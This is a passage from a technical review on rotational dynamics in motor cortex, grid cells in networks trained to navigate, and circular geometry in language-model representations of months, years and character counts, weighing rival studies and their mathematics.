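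Lebedev and colleagues then simulated 218 neurons with no connection to movement. Each neuron fired a single bell-shaped burst, one millisecond after the neuron before it, and the size of the burst was random in each condition. At first jPCA returned noise. Its default settings subtract the average over conditions, which left very little structure because all the simulated conditions had the same timing. They therefore started the whole sequence 150 milliseconds later in half of the conditions, and jPCA returned circles. It returned no circles when all the neurons fired at the same time.

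The simulation shows that jPCA can produce circles without any motor computation, but it is weaker evidence about the monkeys. When Lebedev and colleagues shuffled the real data by randomly reassigning each neuron's responses to different reaches, the firing order survived but the circles disappeared under the default settings. The circles came back when the researchers delayed half of the reaches by 100 milliseconds or left out the subtraction. Lebedev and colleagues blame the subtraction, which they consider arbitrary. But the unshuffled recordings gave circles with the subtraction and no added delay, so a firing order common to all reaches can't be the whole explanation. How neurons vary together between reaches must also contribute. Differences in timing could still play a part, though Churchland and colleagues aligned their recordings to the start of movement and discarded unusual trials,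 which makes differences as large as 100 milliseconds unlikely but doesn't rule out smaller ones.

Lebedev and colleagues also used regression to turn the recordings into a circle and a figure of eight, and the shapes also appeared in reaches left out of the fit. This undermines the rotation finding less than it seems to, because neurons that fire in a reliable order track time, and any function of time can be computed from their activity. The regression also had much more freedom to fit a shape, with 218 weights for each of its two coordinates, whereas choosing a plane in the space of six components takes only eight numbers.

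Their strongest point is that a sequence of activity does not show what produced it. Neurons can peak at different times because they are connected to one another, receive the same input with different delays, or belong to different stages of processing. jPCA would find rotations even if a researcher pooled neurons from different monkeys, which cannot form one dynamical system. In seven of the nine original data sets, the neurons came from the same animal but were not recorded simultaneously.

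Later work extended this argument. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, attribute the rotations to waves of activity travelling through the population. They list studies that applied jPCA to visual, somatosensory and prefrontal cortex, and to tasks such as judging time intervals. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (2021) reports strong rotations in an artificial network trained to make decisions, and describes them as essentially a by-product of neurons activating in sequence.

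Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching are better explained by a dynamical system*, ran a similar simulation and came to the opposite view. Their simulated neurons were tuned to direction and fired in a consistent order. Rotations appeared, as Lebedev and colleagues acknowledge, but Michaels and colleagues still concluded that a dynamical system described the recordings better. Rotations also do not appear in every area. Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018), in *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex during reaching*, compared motor cortex with the neighbouring supplementary motor area, whose individual neurons respond in similarly complex ways, and found different population dynamics there.

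### Surrogate data with the same covariances

Shuffle controls often destroy the smoothness of the activity or the correlations between neurons along with the structure being tested. Real data may then show more of that structure than shuffled data merely because they are smoother, since smoothness alone produces wave-shaped PCA components.

Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham, one of the designers of jPCA, addressed this in *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017). They treated a recording as a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional block of numbers indexed by time, neuron and condition, and calculated its means and its covariances between time points, between neurons and between conditions. They then generated *surrogate data*, artificial recordings that match these means and covariances on average but are otherwise as random as possible. The technique is called *tensor maximum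 entropy* because entropy is the measure of randomness it maximizes.

Matching means and covariances while maximising entropy leads to a Gaussian distribution. Each of the three tables has its own eigenvectors, and every combination of one pattern over time, one over neurons and one over conditions receives an independent random weight. The variance of that weight is

1/(aᵢ + bⱼ + cₖ),

with one number for each pattern. The method adjusts these numbers until the surrogates have the right covariances in all three tables.

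Researchers then run their analysis on many surrogates and see how often the result is as strong as in the real recording. Elsayed and Cunningham applied this test to published findings from prefrontal and motor cortex. The dynamical structure in the motor recordings was stronger than in the surrogates, so the rotations are more than a by-product of smooth activity in correlated neurons.

However, the surrogates do not settle the argument about sequences. Playing a recording backwards leaves the covariances between neurons and between conditions unchanged. It also preserves the covariances between moments, if they depend only on how far apart the moments are. Yet it reverses every rotation and every sequence of peaks, so the three covariance tables cannot fix a common direction for either. A population that merely relayed a wave from elsewhere in the brain could exceed the surrogates by as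 wide a margin as one that generated its own rotation.

Another defence of the dynamical view rests on whether recordings are simpler across neurons or across conditions. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles of Areas M1 and V1* (2016) showed that, in idealised linear models, responses to outside variables have the fewest degrees of freedom across neurons, while responses that follow the population's own dynamics have the fewest across conditions. All the recordings from visual cortex fitted the first pattern, and all those from motor cortex fitted the second. Among existing models of motor cortex, only dynamical ones matched the data. This is good evidence against simple tuning to the hand's movement, but it doesn't easily distinguish motor cortex's own dynamics from dynamics that another area imposes on it.

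Most of this work averaged over many repetitions, which leaves open whether neural activity rotates during single reaches. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, built a method that searches for the plane with the steadiest rotation. They scored the consistency of rotation by dividing its average over trials by its standard deviation. For one kind of reach in a macaque, their method scored 0.89 and jPCA scored 0.05. In a human, the scores were 1.90 and 0.98. So the rotations are not just a product of averaging. But a method that searches for rotation will also find some by chance, which makes comparison with surrogates even more important.

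### Does the rotation generate the movement?

Several experiments suggest that the input u in the equation matters a great deal even after a reach has begun, and therefore that motor cortex does not produce reaches mostly by itself. *Cortical pattern generation during dexterous movement is input-driven* (Sauerbrei and colleagues, 2020) reports that inactivating the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, disturbed both cortical activity and the limb's motion at any stage of a mouse's reach. The current state of the cortex also helped to predict its next change, so internal dynamics played a part.

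Rotations also appear when an animal reacts to a disturbance. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021), monkeys held an arm still until a sudden load pushed it about three centimetres away, then brought it back. Activity rotated in both motor cortex and somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. The same study trained artificial networks to control a simulated arm with sensory feedback. Their activity still rotated after the researchers removed the *recurrent* connections, through which units influence one another over time, so the feedback loop through the arm was enough to produce rotation. In reaching, such a loop cannot explain the rotation before the hand moves, but it could shape the activity that follows.

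The newest studies of input to motor cortex disagree mainly about how much it matters. In *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026) built networks that combined artificial connections with recorded firing rates, and concluded that outside input, not internal processing, drove the changes in population state during a reach. This kind of model shows that input can account for the recordings, but not that it does so in the animal.

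When people with paralysis control a cursor through a brain implant, researchers can study motor cortex without sensory input from a moving limb. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2026) studied two such people. Activity during quick cursor movements looked much like the activity in earlier reaching studies, but the strength of rotation varied between sessions, participants and tasks. When a movement had to last longer, the participant could sustain the activity, which would not be possible if it followed an internal rule without input. An earlier version of the study considers visual feedback as a possible source of the extra input but does not determine whether it is.

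In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Oby and colleagues used a similar technique and found evidence for strong internal constraints. They gave monkeys control of a cursor through their motor cortex activity and challenged them to produce the natural sequences of that activity in reverse, which the monkeys could not do. A mere description of activity does not predict which activity an animal will be unable to produce. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review, likewise takes such experiments as evidence that a network's connections limit how its activity can unfold. The limit could still lie in the wider circuit that feeds motor cortex, and it applies to the order of activity whether or not one calls that order a rotation.

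In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked what rotation might be for by training a recurrent network to steer a robot arm with artificial muscles. The network's activity rotated more strongly than maximum-entropy surrogates, but the signals it sent to the muscles did not rotate. A network without recurrence rotated much less and also reached less accurately, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of rotation from that of skill. When the researchers sent the muscles only the activity along the main rotational axis, the arm moved at right angles to the direction of the reach. They suggest that the rotation helps to correct the arm's course. This idea is specific and testable, but it differs from the 2012 proposal that rotations provide the basic components of muscle activity.

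When neurons peak in a consistent order, their joint activity generally rotates, and for activity at a single frequency this is an algebraic identity. The rotations in motor cortex are stronger than smoothness and correlations alone would produce. Researchers still dispute whether they are also a specific mechanism for generating reaches. Churchland and colleagues see them as a sign of how motor cortex produces movement, Lebedev and colleagues consider them a new name for response delays, and Schwartz and colleagues trace the activity to outside input. To decide between these views, an experimenter would have to predict how the reach will change when the rotation is changed and that input is held fixed, and then test the prediction.

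## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

*Grid cells* are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex of mammals that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. It is hard to tell in a living brain whether an area generates such a pattern or receives it from elsewhere. Researchers have studied grid cells at length in artificial networks, where they choose every input and training target and can change one at a time to see when the pattern disappears.

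A grid cell fires at places that form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Each place has six nearest neighbours, arranged in a hexagon, so researchers call the pattern hexagonal. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but different positions. A rat has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next. The nearby hippocampus contains *place cells*, each of which fires at only one or a few places, in no regular arrangement.

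Most researchers connect grid cells with *path integration*, which is tracking one's position from one's own movements. For example, a person who walks three metres east and four metres north in the dark can work out that the starting point is five metres away. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence for the connection. In one experiment, mice that lacked a particular receptor in the part of the brain that contains grid cells lost their grid patterns but kept other kinds of spatial cell, and did worse at tasks that depend on path integration.

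### The claim that grid cells emerge

If path integration needs grid cells, a network that learns to path integrate might develop them on its own. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 recurrently connected units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction at each moment. Training also penalised large weights and high activity. After training, some units fired on regular lattices, and others fired in bands or along the walls. The wall units appeared earliest in training, much as border cells mature before grid cells in young rats. Cueva and Wei suggested that all these cell types may be a natural way to represent space efficiently.

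However, their lattices had only a few periods and followed the shape of the arena. Square arenas tended to give rectangular lattices, but rats have triangular ones even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei replied that laboratory rats have probably lived in spaces of several shapes, and proposed testing whether rats raised in a single square box develop square grids.

In the same year, Banino and colleagues at DeepMind published *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* in *Nature*. They trained a larger network, whose targets included the activity of simulated place cells, and reported hexagonal units even in a square arena. They wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

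This claim implies that the task causes the lattice pattern, and it invites the conclusion that brains have grid cells because they have to solve the same task.

### Hexagons from place cells

Hexagonal grids had already appeared in a network that did not path integrate. Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, fed 625 simulated place cells into a single unit that received no velocity information. Its learning rule makes the weights converge on the first principal component of the inputs. The unit's map of the arena was a square grid when the weights were unrestricted, but became hexagonal when negative weights were not allowed.

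The *grid score* used to measure this is high when a map resembles itself after a rotation of 60 degrees but not 30. The average score was 0.30 with unrestricted weights and 1.07 with non-negative ones. The grid spacing was about 7.5 times the width of the place fields.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), showed why the same thing happens in networks that do path integrate. If a network must output place-cell activity, its last step is usually a linear map from its hidden units. Let P be a table of the target activity, with a row for every location and a column for every place cell. Let G be the corresponding table for the hidden units, and W the output weights. Training reduces the error

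‖P − GW‖².

Suppose W always takes its best value for the current G, and the columns of G have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. Reducing the error is then the same as increasing

Tr(GᵀΣG), where Σ = PPᵀ.

The matrix Σ is the Gram matrix of the locations, and the columns that maximise this quantity span the same space as its leading eigenvectors, so the best hidden units perform PCA on the place-cell targets. If the place fields cover the arena evenly, the similarity of two locations depends only on their displacement, and the eigenvectors are waves for the same reason given earlier for points on a ring. Each wave's eigenvalue is a place field's power at that spatial frequency.

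The shape of the place fields therefore determines which waves dominate. A plain bell-shaped (Gaussian) field of width σ has power proportional to exp(−σ²k²) at frequency k, so the lowest-frequency waves have the most power. In a square arena these waves run parallel to the walls, and adding one in each direction gives a square lattice.

Now surround the bump with a ring of inhibition, by subtracting a second Gaussian twice as wide that has the same total. The power becomes proportional to

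[exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)]².

This is zero at k = 0 and peaks near k = 0.96/σ, so the dominant waves have a period of about 6.5σ in every direction. A hexagonal lattice built from them has a spacing 2/√3 times that period, or about 7.5σ. Place fields with a centre 10 centimetres wide would give grids with a spacing of about 75 centimetres.

The remaining step is to explain why the waves combine into hexagons. Adding two equally strong waves at right angles gives a square lattice with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2 when the variance is 1. At the same variance, three equally strong waves at 60 degrees to one another, suitably aligned, give a hexagonal lattice with peaks of 2.45 and troughs of only −1.22. A unit that cannot take negative values therefore loses less with the hexagonal pattern. Sorscher and colleagues derived this preference from the third-order term of a penalty on negative activity.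 That term matters only for sets of three waves whose frequency vectors sum to zero, and three vectors of equal length can do this only if they form an equilateral triangle.

They tested the theory on a one-layer network like that of Dordek and colleagues, a simple recurrent network, and the more complex architecture that Banino and colleagues used. All three gave the same results.

| Place fields in the targets or inputs | Limit on the hidden units | Maps that the units learned |
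|---|---|---|
| Broad bumps | None | Square lattices |
| Bumps with an inhibitory surround | None | Irregular, roughly periodic patterns |
| Bumps with an inhibitory surround | No negative values | Hexagonal lattices |

Since the one-layer network received no velocity signal, path integration cannot be necessary for the hexagons.

The theory also casts doubt on a match with biology. Dordek and colleagues had found two modules with a spacing ratio close to 1.4, as in rats. In simulations with many units, Sorscher and colleagues found the same ratio and traced it to the square, wrap-around arena they had chosen for convenience. The slowest waves that fit into such an arena have frequencies in the proportions 1, √2, 2 and √5, and √2 is about 1.41. The arena of Dordek and colleagues was also square and usually wrapped around, so their ratio may come from the arena too.

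### Comparing Banino's units with filtered noise

If you look through enough irregular units, you can easily find one that looks regular. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) used low-pass filtered noise as its null model, made by giving every point in the arena a random value and smoothing the result. The smoothing leaves blobs of similar size at roughly similar distances from each other, and by chance some blobs have six neighbours in a rough hexagon. The units in Banino and colleagues' network had no higher grid scores than these random maps.

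The network also failed outside its training arena. When Sorscher and colleagues removed a wall and let the simulated animal walk out, the hidden units' activity usually froze at its boundary values, whereas real grid cells continue their lattice into the new area.

Sorscher and colleagues then built a simpler recurrent network with non-negative activity and a mild penalty on large weights. Its grids were regular, and it kept track of position well beyond the walls. They concluded that grid cells do arise in networks trained to path integrate, given a few biologically plausible constraints. The article's highlights mention path integration and non-negative firing but not outputs with an inhibitory surround, which are also essential according to its summary.

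### Eleven thousand networks

That omission matters if the outputs, rather than the task, produce the grid. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square to estimate how often networks that path integrate develop grid cells. They varied the architecture, nonlinearity, training algorithm, random starting weights and, above all, the form in which the network had to report its position.

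The researchers counted a network as having learned the task if the animal's position could be read from its outputs to within 10 centimetres. A network passed their deliberately lenient test for grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above the threshold. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90 percent of the networks learned the task, and only about 10 percent of those passed the test for grid cells. These percentages depend on the settings tried. The researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had worked in earlier studies, so a more even search would probably have found fewer grids.

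The form of the output made the largest difference. Networks that output x and y coordinates, or distance and angle from a fixed point, did not develop grid cells, but the score measured hexagonal symmetry, so square lattices like those of Cueva and Wei would not have counted. Networks with Gaussian place cells as outputs did not develop them either. Hexagonal grids appeared reliably only with a particular kind of centre-surround output, the *difference of softmaxes*. A softmax rescales a set of numbers so that they add up to 1, which gives the centre and the surround equal totals.

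The earlier articles had described a simpler output, a difference between two Gaussians of equal height, but their code used softmaxes. The theory explains why this difference matters. If the surround is twice as wide as the centre and equally high, it covers four times the area and outweighs the centre. The slowest waves then have the most power again, and no grid should form. Networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on equal-height Gaussians formed none.

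Other differences of Gaussians do satisfy the theory's condition, but its predictions held up less well for them. Among 1,086 training runs in the region where grids should form, only one scored higher than the networks with softmax outputs. Two repeats of that run with different random seeds scored poorly. The theory identifies the patterns that best fit the targets, but it does not guarantee that training will find them.

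Schaeffer and colleagues also varied the width of the output fields. Wider fields gave wider grids, as the formula above implies, so the programmer's choice of field width determined the grid spacing, and the spacing was not a prediction about the brain. Almost every network had a single cluster of grid spacings, whereas a rat has several modules. When the researchers treated networks with slightly different field widths as the modules of one animal, the ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to 1.4.

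In a further experiment, they made the outputs more like real place cells. Each output cell could have several fields, and the field widths ranged from 6 centimetres to a metre. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared. This is probably the most damaging result for the emergence claim, because the change made the outputs more realistic.

### The reply and the rejoinder

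Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues describe the reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), but as opponents they are not neutral. They say Sorscher and colleagues read the criticism as an accusation of hidden fine-tuning. Sorscher's group answered that their theory already explained when grids appear, that the grids were robust to changes in the width of the output fields, and that Gaussian outputs could also produce lattices with suitable settings. They released new code to show this.

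Schaeffer and colleagues disputed each point in a rejoinder. They objected that researchers had chosen outputs that lead to grids and then presented the grids as a result of path integration. They said they had never objected to tuning itself, which all deep learning requires. They also said the theory describes the frequencies in the training targets and includes nothing about velocity or the dynamics of recurrent networks.

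The reply had covered field widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues had originally tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres in networks of 1,024 units. They repeated this with 4,096 units, to match the reply, and again found that modest changes in width could make the grids vanish.

The new code for Gaussian outputs did produce square lattices, but it used an architecture like that of Banino and colleagues, with *dropout*, which randomly switches off half of the relevant units at each training step. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, the lattices disappeared and the network tracked position just as well. In the simpler recurrent networks, they tried Gaussian fields between 5 and 50 centimetres wide and found no more grid structure than in filtered noise.

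They also found that non-negative activity raised the networks' scores for hexagonal symmetry, but raised their scores for square symmetry even more, so it does not favor hexagons as clearly as the theory suggests. One possible reason is that the theory assumes hidden units with orthogonal maps. In both real grid cells and those in the trained networks, many cells in a module have nearly identical maps, which violates this assumption.

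Despite the tone of their exchange, the two groups agree that the frequencies in the targets largely determine whether a lattice forms and how wide it is. They disagree about whether one can still say that grid cells emerge from path integration, and about how well the theory describes networks in practice. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) still states in its introduction that networks trained on path integration develop grid-like activity, and does not mention the outputs there. Its own networks were instead trained to predict the next sensory observation from movement signals and earlier, distorted observations, and they developed both grid and place cells.

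### What path integration adds

Dorrell and Whittington don't fully side with either group. They find the sensitivity to settings interesting but not fatal, since the brain could use the settings that work. They think the output fields are a more serious problem. Plain Gaussians fit place cells in the hippocampus better than Gaussians with an inhibitory surround do, and nobody has found evidence of the link between place and grid cells that the theory requires.

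Yet they argue that path integration contributes something that PCA cannot. When a network only has to encode place cells, its hexagonal units fall into two groups whose lattices differ in orientation by about 30 degrees, a split not seen in real modules. When the same kind of network also has to path integrate, the lattices line up.

Aligned lattices suit path integration. Suppose every field of cell B lies exactly one step north of a field of cell A. If A is active and the animal takes a step north, B should become active next, whichever of A's fields the animal was in, so the same connections work everywhere. This arrangement is inefficient for merely encoding position, because each cell in the module responds identically at two places one lattice spacing apart. Differently oriented lattices would help to distinguish those places. Alignment is therefore better evidence for path integration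 than the hexagonal pattern is.

Other studies replaced the centre-surround outputs with the geometric requirement that equal steps in space produce equal changes in activity, regardless of place and direction. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, found a condition of this kind crucial for hexagonal patterns in several types of recurrent network. In *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025), a model without path integration needed two further penalties to form hexagons, while a recurrent version that tracked position needed neither. This again suggests that the task helps produce the hexagons. But Dorrell and Whittington analysed one version of the geometric requirement and found that it favours waves of an intermediate frequency, just as centre-surround outputs do, and that a length chosen by the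 researcher sets the spacing.

Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge without being built in, one that they developed with other colleagues and one from Schaeffer's group. Both combine path integration with an objective that stops rewarding the network for separating two places once their activity patterns differ enough. Training then concentrates on places whose patterns are still too similar, and combinations of modules separate those efficiently. Schaeffer's network had no place-cell targets.

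Dorrell and Whittington conclude from these models that the field largely agrees on an explanation, which is that grid cells are an accurate code for position that allows path integration and respects biological limits such as non-negative firing. This is much more qualified than the 2018 claim, and their own model supports it. They also acknowledge that no single model yet reproduces all the main features of grid cells.

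### The attractor account

An older explanation starts from the connections between neurons rather than from a task. In *continuous attractor* models, one can picture the grid cells on a sheet. In a common version, each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits neurons slightly further away. Activity settles into a hexagonal arrangement of bumps. When the animal moves, velocity signals push the bumps across the sheet, and a neuron fires each time a bump passes over it. The places where the neuron fires therefore form a hexagonal lattice on the floor.

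Hexagonal firing patterns are no better evidence for this account than for the trained networks. Modellers chose the connections between neurons on the sheet so that hexagons would form. Sorscher and colleagues also showed that the mathematics is almost the same for the sheet and the trained networks. The equation for how a hidden unit in their network learns its map has the same form as the equation for activity on the sheet, except that the similarity between locations replaces the connections between neurons.

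However, fixed connections imply that two neurons that are neighbours on the sheet should fire together in every environment, and even when the animal is asleep and receives no information about its position. A map of one arena does not show this. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that experiments confirmed these predictions. Fyhn and colleagues found in 2007 that the relations between grid cells stayed stable across environments, and Gardner and colleagues found in 2019 that they stayed stable during sleep. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that deep learning models should meet the same standard. Ila Fiete, one of Schaeffer's co-authors, helped to develop the attractor models, but the standard still seems fair.

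The models also predict that the states of a module form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and Gardner and colleagues reported one in 2022. In a moving animal, the torus adds little to what the maps of individual cells already show. If all the cells in a module repeat with the same lattice, walking one lattice spacing in any of its directions returns the whole population to its starting state, and a surface that closes on itself in two independent directions is a torus. Stable relations between cells during sleep are stronger evidence because no sequence of visited places can impose them then, although another brain area with the same structure still could.

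Evidence about connections narrows this possibility. Some grid cells fire only when the animal faces a particular direction. In attractor models, these cells push the bumps by exciting neurons slightly further along the sheet in that direction. Dorrell and Whittington report that Vollan and colleagues recently estimated connections from spike timing and found the shifted pattern that the models require.

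Whether trained networks use the same mechanism is unclear. Sorscher and colleagues found that the stable states of their trained networks lay approximately on a torus. When they arranged the units on a sheet by activity, the average connections showed the expected excitation and inhibition. Removing the units with the highest grid scores damaged the network's ability to track position, while removing the lowest-scoring units made little difference. But according to Dorrell and Whittington, two later studies found that units with band-like maps did most of the path integration in similar networks, which could still do it without their grid units. A third study explained that the networks track movement along separate directions and then combine the bands into grids because the training objective rewards grids.

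In networks with centre-surround outputs, the hexagonal lattice comes mainly from the targets, since its presence and spacing depend on them. The underlying waves are a generic consequence of covering an arena evenly with place fields. The hexagonal appearance of Banino's units is best regarded as an artifact, because filtered noise gets the same scores. Sorscher and colleagues still consider path integration central to producing grid cells, while Schaeffer and colleagues deny that it is sufficient. The alignment of the lattices does seem to depend on path integration. In the brain, the attractor circuit is a good candidate for a specific mechanism, because attractor models correctly predicted how grid cells would behave in new environments and during sleep.

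## Circles and ripples in language model representations

Researchers designed the training targets of the grid-cell networks, but a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary text. Researchers have still found circles, curves and maps in the activation vectors that each layer of a model produces for every token, and these shapes match the calendar, history and geography. The shapes could come from the text, so finding them does not show that the models calculate with them.

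### Circles, timelines and character counts

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need at least two dimensions. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. To find candidates, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They then grouped directions that pointed similar ways. Out of 1,000 groups in the small language model GPT-2, the group for weekdays ranked 9th for irreducibility, years of the twentieth century 15th, and months 28th. The items in each of these groups lay in order around a circle. The larger Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third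 principal components. The first reflected how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark looked for representations of places and dates in Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fed names into the models, recorded the activation vector at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude or a date. According to *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024), the place names covered the world, the United States and New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark compared the linear probes with nonlinear ones and tested the probes on whole blocks of places left out of the probes' training data.

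Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line. The model predicts line breaks in the right places in documents with a fixed line width, so it must keep track of this count, which the text never states. The researchers averaged the model's activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance between them. The cosine similarity between two averages was high for nearby counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again for counts further apart still. The researchers call this pattern *ringing* and describe the curve as rippled.

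### How word counts become waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced these shapes to a much simpler kind of model. A *word embedding* model such as word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, and learns it only from which words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur together. Karkada and colleagues work with the table

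Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts. If they occur together twice as often, the entry is 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67, close to the logarithm of 2.

Karkada and other colleagues had earlier shown that word2vec approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of this table. These eigenvectors give the words' coordinates, just as the eigenvectors of a Gram matrix give PCA coordinates. The embeddings' inner products reproduce the table M exactly if the embeddings have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues.

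In English Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January goes with February about as often as November goes with December. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*. It makes the months' part of the table nearly circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves, as they were for the points on a ring. If x runs from −1 to 1 over the year and co-occurrence fades with distance as exp(−distance/σ), wrapped around the year, the embedding of a month is, up to an overall scale,

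(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …),

and for closely spaced dates the amplitudes satisfy

aₘ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²m²).

The first two coordinates place the months on a circle, and the next two place them on another circle, which they go round twice a year. If co-occurrence among the twelve months falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every two months of separation, the first circle accounts for half of the variance and the second for about a fifth. The third coordinate gives the months a saddle shape in three-dimensional plots because cos 2θ = cos²θ − sin²θ, which raises two opposite sides of the first circle and lowers the other two.

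A range of years has a first and a last, so its waves do not join end to end, and this shifts their frequencies slightly. Karkada and colleagues also derived these frequencies. If σ is very large compared with the whole span of years, their formula gives each component the same share of the variance as in a long random walk, and PCA produces the same curve for both.

Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the word counts rather than the embeddings, so their prediction of the shape could have been wrong. The predicted curves matched Wikipedia embeddings in frequency and relative amplitude, though usually not in absolute size. For both months and years, plots for the language model Gemma 2 2B looked much the same. For the 48 contiguous US states, they assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres. Under this assumption, the leading components vary slowly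 across the map, and they found similar patterns in the word embeddings, in Gemma and in a text-embedding model.

Some representations deviate from the theory's predictions. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years. "May" sits off the circle of months in word embeddings because it is also a common verb, but in Gemma it moves back towards the circle when the prompt makes clear that it means the month. Gemma splits years into single digits and so gives 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar vectors, which the theory does not predict. The largest component of Gemma's representations of the states mostly separated one-token names from two-token names, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

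### Why a straight line can read a curve

Waves also explain much of the success of linear probes, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues proved that the error shrinks as the probe uses more components, and they confirmed the predicted rate on embeddings of years.

On a timeline with two ends, half a cycle of a sine wave, rising from one end to the other, has a squared correlation of 0.986 with position. Smooth data nearly always have a first principal component of this shape, so an accurate linear probe for dates is weak evidence that a model has a dedicated axis for time. Gurnee and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.985 with a linear probe for the character count, although the counts lie on a strongly curved path. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fitted curves to the same kind of data that Gurnee and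 Tegmark had used, including 29,503 songs, books and films with release dates from 1950 to 2020. He found that several different smooth functions of the date could be read linearly from Llama 2-7b.

### Removing the months' shared contexts

If the circle came only from months appearing together, removing those appearances should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every month-month entry in the co-occurrence table to the value expected by chance, although their abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. They then computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the original values of the edited entries.

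Other words' co-occurrences with the months had preserved the calendar structure. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that N words each appear most often near the months of a particular time of year. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves then grow in proportion to N, while pairs of months fill only 144 entries of the table. When N is large, changing those entries barely changes the leading eigenvectors. The limited number of dimensions also matters, because embeddings with enough dimensions would reproduce the edited entries too.

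Karkada and colleagues checked this explanation by computing embeddings from very small vocabularies. The twelve month names and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, again without any month-month information. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

On this account, the circle doesn't show that a model has worked out that the calendar repeats or built a mechanism for calculating with it, because a table of word counts has the same circle and can't calculate anything. The account still explains more than the general result that PCA turns smooth similarity into waves. It identifies where the similarity comes from, predicts the size of each wave, and explains why the shape survives damage to the data. The account is less well supported for language models than for word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues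 proved their results only for word embeddings and did not retrain Gemma on altered text, so the evidence that the account applies to Gemma is that its representations look similar.

### Chords and stars

Such symmetries can also produce shapes other than circles. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to any *group*, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. If swapping words according to the group leaves their co-occurrence unchanged, the group's basic patterns determine the embedding. For calendar shifts, these patterns are sines and cosines.

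The musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving all the chords up or down in pitch, or exchanging major and minor through an inversion, should leave the co-occurrence table roughly unchanged. A table with exactly these symmetries has only 19 free parameters, but it accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the real table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The theory predicts that major and minor chords lie on interleaved circles, and the main circle was the circle of fifths that musicians use to arrange keys. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.91 in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

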